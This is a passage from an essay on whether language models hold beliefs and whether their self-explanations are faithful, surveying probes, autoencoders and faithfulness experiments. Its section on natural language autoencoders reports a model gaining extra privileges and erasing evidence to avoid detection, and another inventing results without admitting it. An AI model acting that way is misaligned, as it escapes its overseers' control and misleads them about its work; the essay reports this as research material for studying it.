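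A model may also carry information that it neither reports nor uses. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play games with hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, usually recovered these facts more accurately than the models stated them. Playing optimally on the recovered information would have improved the models' results in about 95 per cent of games. Sobotka and colleagues call this information "internal beliefs", but accept that it need not be belief in the philosopher's sense. An interpretationist has good reason to agree, since a state that barely affects a model's behaviour can't help much in predicting that behaviour.

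### How beliefs change with evidence

An applicant who sends in three years of accounts wants to know how they will change the system's belief. Bayes' theorem gives the change for a perfectly rational believer. If a patient has a 25 per cent chance of being ill, the odds are 1 to 3. A test result three times as common among ill people as among healthy ones multiplies the odds by three, so they become 3 to 3, a 50 per cent chance.

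Pal and colleagues compared models' updated estimates of diabetes risk with what Bayes' theorem implied from the models' own figures, and found large differences. For every model except GPT-4o, the estimate predicted the diagnosis less well after the model had received more information about the patient. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found more mixed results. Some of the methods they tried for getting models to take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact calculation. The researchers take this to show that the models' probabilities are inaccurate to begin with, so a correct calculation carries the error forward. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models update more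 consistently with the theorem.

People break Bayes' theorem too, and we still say they have beliefs. But breaking the theorem does limit what a belief explanation can predict. If we know that a model puts someone's risk at 25 per cent, we can predict what it will decide now, and Smolin and Wilder showed how accurate such predictions are. To predict what it will decide after reading that person's accounts, we also need to know how it handles evidence, which their main test did not measure.

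### Beliefs under pressure

Models sometimes change their answers without receiving any evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five claims, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and so can't be certain of anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it. The eight models from October 2025 typically gave way within three to eight turns. Some of their successors, tested in February 2026, resisted for longer and rejected the appeals to friendship, but every model eventually gave way in at least one conversation.

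Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these propositions as core beliefs, which people tend to keep even when they cannot answer an objection. The evidence gives this only limited support, because the researchers counted a model as giving way even if it only suspended judgement in one of five runs. They do not report how often models gave way, and they did not try the same script on people.

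An interpretationist will find it hard to describe a model that has just agreed that the Earth is flat, because the instance may have changed its mind or may be playing along with an insistent user. The researchers told the models not to pretend and excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they acknowledge that this cannot rule out unspoken pretence. GPT-4o went on to describe ships that fade into the haze without dipping below the horizon, which is consistent with believing in a flat Earth but also with telling a story about one. Asking the model for the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney would reveal more. If it still calculated the route on a globe, its agreement would be a poor guide to what it believed.

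### Easy questions asked many times

Models that nearly always answer correctly can be unreliable even without pressure. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, these five averaged about 86 per cent.

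Some of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it sometimes got right. On Chalmers's view, only the consistent errors could express false beliefs.

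The exam, however, measures correctness directly and belief only indirectly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so many of them are more like misreading a picture than holding an odd belief. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that earlier models had got wrong, which makes it harder than a random sample of easy questions. Still, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its other variants, which supports Byers. A model that fails on one picture of mugs but succeeds on three similar ones is harder to excuse than a child who miscounts a long row.

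### What successful prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Suppose a spreadsheet calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from her profile and recommends screening whenever the risk is at least 1/(1 + *r*). Given each bet or error cost as a value of *r*, it would be more consistent than any of the nine models. Anyone who thinks the spreadsheet has no beliefs must think belief takes more than this kind of consistency. They might require a much wider range of behaviour, which a language model is better able to show, or the right kind of internal states.

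The test also doesn't fully settle what a latent belief is about. A model that had only a general impression of how unhealthy each patient was might rank the patients in much the same order, and its 16 outputs would still agree with one another. Researchers could distinguish a belief about patients' kidneys from this general impression by including patients who are seriously ill but have healthy kidneys.

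For someone refused a loan, the main limitation is that *z* represents how likely the model takes an outcome to be, but not why it takes it to be that likely. If a bank ran this test on its model and got good results, it could fairly tell the applicant that the model refused her because it thought she would probably default. The bank could not add that the model thought this because her income was unstable, since her postcode might have raised *z* by the same amount and every prediction would have been the same.

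## Looking for beliefs inside a network

To learn why a model predicts that an applicant will default, researchers can search its internal activity for the steps that led to the prediction. Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability, which means explaining what an AI system does by working out its propositional attitudes. He is mainly interested in doing this from the system's internal mechanisms.

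The project has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined trying to learn what a man called Karl believes and wants, starting from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person's brain, but engineers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a network.

### A log of thoughts

The goal Chalmers sets is a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. His miniature example, for a chess program, has four entries:

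1. Goal: to win this game.
2. Judgement, with credence 0.8: if the queen moves to f8, the game is won.
3. Goal: to move the queen to f8.
4. Action: the queen moves to f8.

The household robot that ordered beer kept a similar log, but a separate system would have to infer every entry for a trained network. The log could not be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or it is Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the active or most significant attitudes. He would also like the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it, which he calls reason logging. A refused loan applicant needs those links more than the rest of the log, because they would show whether irregular deposits or her postcode led to the judgement that she would default.

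Finding concepts such as "income" and "unstable" in a network is far from enough to show that the system believes an income is unstable. "Kill" and "humans" might both be active because the model is refusing to help a murderer. Even if the network represents the full proposition, the system could believe it, have it as a goal or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

### Information and use

Saying what an internal state represents requires a theory of what gives states their content. Chalmers finds two ideas in most such theories. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, meaning what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. The second is that a state's content depends on how the system uses the state in later processing and behaviour.

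Suppose a network assesses loan applications, and a pattern of activity appears in it whenever an applicant's deposits are irregular. The pattern carries information about deposits. If engineers strengthen it and the estimated chance of default rises, the network also uses it. But a pattern might carry information about a letter's typeface without affecting the estimate, and strengthening an arbitrary pattern that carries no information about the applicant might raise the estimate just by disrupting the calculation.

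Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for these concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories now combine the two. A method for reading networks is easier to judge if we know which of the two it relies on.

### Methods from 2022 to 2024

Researchers have moved past the methods that Chalmers reviews but still build on them. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues popularized in 2022, is meant to locate where a network stores a fact. They gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then scrambled the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and restored the original activity one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Activity in a certain middle layer mattered most,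 apart from the final step before the output, where a large effect was expected.

Researchers could then retrain that layer to produce "Rome". The edited model generated text that placed the tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. That looks like a changed belief, since the edit affected advice as well as the original sentence. But when researchers gave the model "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", although someone who believed the tower was in Rome might. Causal tracing also relies almost entirely on use, and it handles only one fact at a time, which someone must choose in advance.

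Later attempts have implanted beliefs more deeply. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes 2025 work by Slocum and colleagues, who found that further training can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, though beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remained brittle.

Probes test whether a network's internal activity carries information about something. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the position from its internal activity. One probe, for example, distinguished the activity when square e4 held a black tile from the activity when it did not. Such a correlation might be a by-product that the network never uses, so the researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile. The network then chose moves that suited a white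 tile on e4. This is still one of the clearest cases for attributing a representation to a network, because the activity both carried information about the board and affected the network's moves. However, the method requires researchers to know the true state of whatever they are probing for, which is much harder for an applicant's prospects than for a board game.

A probe of this kind also covers only one proposition. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem in 2024 with probes that assemble propositions from parts. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru. One probe finds the names and another finds the countries, but neither shows who lives where. A third, the binding probe, pairs each name with the country that has matching values in a particular part of the network's activity. The output is a list of statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). This partly solves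 the problem of "kill" and "humans", since it captures how concepts combine, but only for kinds of statement that researchers have planned for. The method does not distinguish believing that Greg lives in Italy from wanting him to.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activity using a very large set of units, only a few of which can be active at once, and then rebuilds the original activity from them. Researchers don't need to list concepts in advance. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only around 100 active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. One unit responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that unit, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

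Chalmers's main reservation is that most of these units correspond at best to concepts, and some may not correspond even to those. A unit for "sycophancy" was active when the model flattered people, but one can flatter without having the concept of flattery. Interpreting the units was also laborious. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a person or a model has to look at the inputs that activate each unit most strongly and name what they have in common, and this is the slowest and least reliable stage. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists further defects, including units that never activate, duplicate one another or change when researchers repeat the training. Since 2025, much of the effort has moved to training language models to describe a network's internal activity directly.

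### Four standards for a belief

A probe can be accurate without having found anything like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model should know the answer, what researchers decode from the state is mostly true.
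- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it disbelieves that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence changes nothing.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding works for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds at its tasks, and because interpreters need a starting assumption. A traveller learning an unknown language also begins by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining.

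A probe can easily be accurate by accident, so accuracy alone is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones very well, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" in earlier work, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had seen other negated sentences in training. The probes had therefore not found the model's view of whether a statement was true. Coherence is also insufficient on its own, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent a property as "this is true".

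To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. The test isn't clear-cut, because a deceptive model would also behave differently if its beliefs changed.

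Herrmann and Levinstein's case for looking inside a network is partly out of date. They argued in 2024 that language models behave in too few ways for anyone to infer beliefs from behaviour alone, and that the models do no long-term planning. Models now carry out long tasks, and Smolin and Wilder inferred useful latent beliefs from outputs alone. Herrmann and Levinstein's other argument still holds. A model that recommends job candidates could rely on race while giving a respectable justification, and examining what the model computed is one way to find out.

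### Applying the standards to a model playing Darwin

The experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues is a good test of the standards because it separates a model's output from a probe's readings. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin in 1882. For each character, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

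After training on 300 answers written in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character 98 per cent of the time. But the scores for statements of the character's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale, and the model defended those statements 14 per cent of the time when a questioner challenged them. A more thorough form of character training moved the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the statements 62 per cent of the time.

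Sturgeon and colleagues also examined models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They tested different falsehoods this time, such as denials of historical atrocities. The score for the most affected kind of statement rose by 0.28. Across all the kinds tested, the model defended 56 per cent of the statements and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time.

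The probe meets the accuracy standard reasonably well, since true statements that the characters would also have accepted scored 0.86 under the lighter training. But the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, which is high for something the model supposedly takes to be false. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Statements that educated people once believed would score high on that property. The probe also reads only the last token of each statement and classifies the statement only as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which adds the category "neither", found that probes of this general kind performed and generalised worse.

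The main comparison varied who would have believed a statement, so it gives little evidence about whether the decoded beliefs are coherent. Other work suggests that it is realistic to require beliefs to be nearly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' measured beliefs are rarely exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustment to become so.

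The evidence on uniformity is mixed. The researchers chose which layers to read by testing probes on sets of statements left out of training, which favours probes that work across subjects. But in one layer of Llama, the direction that separates true from false turned by about 55 degrees as a result of emergent misalignment. The researchers therefore trained new probes for the altered models, although the old probes showed shifts at least as large as the new ones did. A bank that retrains its model every month could not assume that last month's probe still works.

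There is some encouraging evidence of use, since the scores and the behaviour rose together between the lighter and the more thorough character training. But the thorough training shifted the scores less than half as much as emergent misalignment did, and still produced at least as much defence of falsehoods. Intervening on the activity would be stronger evidence, and Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which pushing activity along a truth direction made models more truthful.

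The state the probe detects is therefore fairly belief-like, which is enough to cast doubt on explanations that present a character's beliefs as the model's own. If the model playing Darwin says it gave an answer because it believes in the aether, it was more likely staying in character.

### Two answers competing during one decision

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tracked models' beliefs as the models decided on an answer. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and added a false claim, for instance that the capital is New York. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer.

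To see which answer dominated along the way, the researchers copied the model's activity at many points in its reasoning into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in a prompt about to describe "x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. The dominance of Paris is the share of points where this happens. If Paris is present at 60 per cent of the points and New York at 25 per cent, the difference is 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35. A negative figure means that the false answer dominates. The medians for 300 factual questions were as follows:

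| What the prompt added | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an order to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
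| The false claim, with an order to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both models gave more weight to an encyclopaedia than to Reddit, though for Llama the difference was small. The balance also tended to match the final answer. To test whether it caused the answer, the researchers took activity that encoded the losing answer and added it at intervals while the model reasoned. In Gemma, strengthening the false answer moved the model's preference towards it in 85 per cent of cases, and strengthening the true answer did so in 67 per cent. The figures for Llama were 76 and 83 per cent, where chance would be 50. Adding noise or unrelated material had no similar effect. A second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, showed the same pattern but with smaller differences between prompts.

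This is good evidence that the model uses these representations, but less clearly evidence that it has beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" to mean the representation of a concept, such as Paris, and they say it need not be something the model holds true. The last row of the table shows why this matters. Someone told to accept whatever a customer says will have "New York" in mind and will answer "New York" without believing it. On Chalmers's distinction, the researchers have found a concept that guides the answer, but the model's attitude remains an open question. They also report some signs that models can monitor these states, which bears on whether self-reports are grounded.

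### Models that put activity into words

The newest methods produce whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles trained on about a million examples and applied to four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers can ask an oracle any question, but the answer may not be useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

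In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that does not need questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns the activity *h* into a short English text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as the average of

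1 − cos(AR(z), h)

AR(z) is the rebuilt activity, and the cosine is 1 when it points in the same direction as the original. If a text leaves out something important about the activity, the reconstruction is less accurate and training adjusts the verbaliser. Unlike a probe, the verbaliser can be trained without a list of true propositions.

Developers already use these texts to check models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The verbalised activity described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. This mental-state explanation, read from inside a network, is the sort of entry Chalmers wanted in a thought log.

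It is harder to tell whether such an entry is true. Bazzani and Mossing built tests with known answers, using the small model Qwen3-8B. In one, they gave it clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some of the verbalised texts contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. But the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

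Another test examined whether the verbalised activity could show what had caused an answer. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered wrongly, the researchers removed the mark and asked again, to find out whether the mark had been responsible. They then gave another model the verbalised activity and asked it whether the mark had been responsible. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised them much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of this kind did no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change what a model did. This is a serious gap for a refused applicant who wants to know whether different deposits would have changed the decision.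 Rerunning the model with different deposits is still the better way to find out.

Part of the difficulty comes from the training, which rewards a text for containing enough information to rebuild the activity, whether or not it describes what the model uses the activity for. A verbaliser could do well by repeating the passage the model had just read. Consistent with this, some useful content appeared early in training and then faded, even as the reconstructions improved. The texts also contain many false claims. A short final phase of training that penalised them helped considerably, but applying the penalty throughout training made the texts vague.

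### Whether a network knows anything

Researchers often describe what they find in a network as knowledge. Since knowledge requires truth, Meng and colleagues' edited model could at most believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, because the belief is true only by luck. Similarly, a network that represents an applicant's income as unstable because of a stain on her form doesn't know that her income is unstable, even if that is true.

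In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) ask what kind of knowledge a language model could have. They start from world models, which are simplified representations that preserve the structure of real things and of how they affect one another. People reason and plan using such models of solid objects, spaces they can walk through, and other people with beliefs and desires. Yildirim and Paul call this knowledge "worldly" and suggest that AI may have produced a different kind.

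The distinction fits the older experiments well. The Othello network has something like a world model of a very small world, since its representation mirrors the board square by square and guides its moves. The edited fact about the Eiffel Tower looks different, because a map that shows the tower in Rome can be read starting from either the tower or Rome, but the edited model could only connect the two when starting from the tower.

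A model may also carry information that it cannot state. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine other languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. It did better with descriptions of its own activity than with the essay itself for almost every phrasing of the question. The same was true for the age of bloggers and the period of old books. The activity carries the information by Chalmers's first criterion, though the test does not show that the model used it. A bank's model that read applicants' letters could pick up their native language in the same way, and a sincere list of its reasons might leave this out.

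### Objections to the whole project

One objection is that the content of a belief depends on more than what is inside the believer. If Putnam is right that two people who are alike inside can mean different things by "water", even knowing everything inside a network would not fully determine what it believes. Chalmers offers two main replies. Interpreters can include facts about the network's surroundings in their evidence, or they can restrict themselves to the part of the content that depends only on what is inside. For most purposes, a description such as "the clear liquid around here" can replace "water".

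These replies are enough to predict decisions. Suppose two banks run identical copies of a model on identical forms from different women, and both applications are refused. The same description, "this applicant's income is unstable", explains both refusals, but it may be true of one woman and false of the other. Someone has to check their accounts to find out, so the first reply is needed once an applicant disputes the belief.

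Another objection is that belief is the wrong category for networks. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude notions inherited from everyday psychology. These notions might fit a network even worse than a brain. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to replace them with more precise categories, but he doubts that anyone can do without some notion of a system's goals and its model of the world. A list of a chess program's calculations might be enough to predict every move, but it would be very hard to follow, would leave out why the program moved its queen, and would miss what different games have in common.

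This is a good defence of looking for beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that they are there. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that nothing in a language model may meet their standards, and they think attributing beliefs to it would then be much less helpful. An interpretationist would disagree if the model's decisions fitted a belief well enough. The disagreement matters less to a refused applicant than to philosophers. If engineers found no state corresponding to "her income is unstable", the bank might still predict its model's decisions by attributing that belief to it, but it could not point to anything in the model as the step that led to her refusal.

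## Whether a model's stated reasons match what it does

A bank can ask a language model to explain its refusal instead of searching the model's internal activity for the step that led to it. A self-report like this is faithful to the extent that it matches how the model actually decides. Most tests of faithfulness compare a model's stated reasons with its decisions when the case changes.

### An explanation is more text

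When someone asks a language model to explain an answer, the model processes the conversation again with the request added and generates the explanation one token at a time, as it did the answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this text is therefore not a real explanation. A real one, he says, draws on facts about the mechanism, such as the training data, the weights or the activity that produced the answer. If the model has no access to those facts while it writes, its text cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still predicted text. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

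The argument shows that nothing in the way a model writes an explanation guarantees its truth. But it depends on a condition that may not always hold. The same weights produce both the refusal and the explanation, and the network processes the same application both times. Whatever made it treat irregular deposits as a bad sign might also make it cite them in its explanation. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

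A true explanation also doesn't have to describe the mechanism. Sarkar acknowledges that people rarely mention brain processes when they explain what someone did, and that their explanations usually work well enough. He also counts LIME's output as a real explanation, although LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs. An applicant would learn at least as much from a self-report that correctly identified the inputs that mattered as from LIME's output.

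In an early experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted a cue in the prompt that biased models' answers, and the models gave other reasons for the answers the cue had caused. Tests of this kind have become less informative because newer models follow such cues less often. A model that ignores the cue has no influence from it to report, so the test cannot show whether its explanations are true.

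### Predicting the next patient

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) proposed testing whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. The test does not need the model to make a mistake.

One patient in their data is a man in his forties with normal cholesterol, normal blood pressure and chest pain that is not typical of heart disease. Suppose a model says he does not have heart disease and explains that the risk is low at his age. An observer must then predict the model's answer for a man who is over 60 but otherwise identical. An observer who knows only the first answer would probably predict "no heart disease" again. An observer who has also read the explanation might predict the opposite. If the model does change its answer, the explanation has helped. An explanation that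 cited only the type of chest pain would have left the observer with the wrong prediction.

Mayne and colleagues measure the help with what they call normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70 answers out of 100 correctly without explanations and 80 with them, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33 per cent, meaning that the explanations removed a third of the errors. A negative figure would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate. The NSG is a stricter standard than Zerilli's "better than chance", because observers already know the model's first answer and have to predict better than they could from that answer alone.

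The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered subjects such as diabetes, income, employee turnover and moral dilemmas involving a car. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases came from real records, which avoids the implausible patients that random edits can create. Five language models, some of them among the 18 tested, served as observers.

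Every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11 and 37 per cent. The average NSG was 43 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas. Even a perfect explanation would score below 100 per cent, because models answer partly at random. For one Qwen model, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have scored 78 per cent, but its explanations scored only 36, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

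Larger models in the Qwen family gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models more often succeeded when asked to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Prompts that guided the models with rationales led to smaller edits that agreed better with human judgement, but these explanations were less faithful because fewer of the edits changed the decision.

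### Explanations by other models

Perhaps any sensible remark about heart disease would help an observer, whoever wrote it. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three best models in each family:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
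|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, an advantage a model has over outside observers in describing itself.

The advantage is small, however. The borrowed explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what observers learned was apparently common knowledge about which facts matter in such cases. The comparison also favored the models, because the outsider was explaining its own identical answer and had not studied the other model's decisions. An auditor who had seen a thousand of those decisions might explain the model better than the model does. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive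 from a model's inputs and outputs, but they did not test an outsider who had seen many of those inputs and outputs.

### Explanations that mislead

Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men, so the principle cannot have decided both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

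Unlike this example, the wider pattern does not look like a hidden bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person differed in education or occupation, but not if the second person differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

The larger models misled all the observers about 7 per cent of the time. If the rate were the same for loans, a bank that refused 1,000 people would mislead roughly 70 of them about the effect of some change in their circumstances. These tasks gave the models no clear incentive to misreport, so the rate could be higher where such an incentive exists.

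### A useless tool that brought relief

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether models' reports about themselves stay the same when only the language around a task changes. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that supposedly cleared internal caches and returned them to a neutral state. The tool had no effect on the task, which remained impossible.

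After a model used the tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. A tool described only as checking the system's status had a much smaller effect, and none on Claude's ratings. Szeider then told the models to rate only their progress and to ignore any talk of strain. The ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell when they used the tool, while Claude stopped using it and GPT-5.1 rarely used it.

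The ratings may have been false, or the description may have changed something in the models and the models reported that change correctly. Szeider compares the second possibility to a placebo. A patient who feels less pain after a sugar pill is reporting the pain accurately. Either way, the ratings did not show how the task was going.

This is weaker evidence against self-explanations than it may seem, because a rating of strain is not a reason for a decision. Mayne and colleagues could check explanations against what the models decided next, whereas Szeider had no independent measure of strain. The method would reveal more if researchers applied it to confidence, as Szeider suggests. For example, a bank could change its model's prompt only by adding the message "calibration complete". If the model then reported more confidence that an applicant would default but made the same decisions,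 its stated confidence would be a poor guide to its degree of belief.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can also train models to give better explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that such training raised the correlation between the influence models predicted and the actual influence from near zero to over 0.66. But the training also changes the model, so its answers may shift while the training examples still describe the old ones. The model could then learn to give explanations that no longer match how it answers.

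Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were absent. The training minimised

error in the explanations + λ × change in the ordinary answers

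where λ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original answers.

The answers drifted somewhat anyway. Suppose the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, so the trained model was taught to say that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model now chooses B in both cases, that explanation is false, and the correct one is that the answer would not change. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for a task in which models judged people's conduct from stories told in the first or third person, and 63 per cent for one about refusing requests from users in different roles. Guo and colleagues call this match introspective coupling. It disappeared when λ was zero and the answers could drift freely.

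In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. Its explanations of how a hint affected its answers were still 90.5 per cent accurate, which is hard to explain as imitation of the training examples. Changes to the model's internal activity that shifted its answers also tended to shift its explanations, which bears on whether the explanations are caused by what they describe.

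This is encouraging for a bank that retrains its model every month, because last month's probe may no longer work but the model's explanations might still be accurate. However, Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and their question always named it. "Would your answer change without the hint?" is easier to answer than "Why did you refuse me?", which requires the model to find the relevant fact itself. An applicant refused because of her postcode may never think to ask about it.

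### People who misreport their reasons

People also give confident explanations that are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

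Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by recalling how they made it. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a job application and rated the applicant, then said how facts such as her looks or a cup of coffee she had spilled had influenced them. Other women, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The two groups gave very similar answers, which were right about what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence but wrong about the other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Mayne and colleagues applied essentially this standard when they swapped explanations between models.

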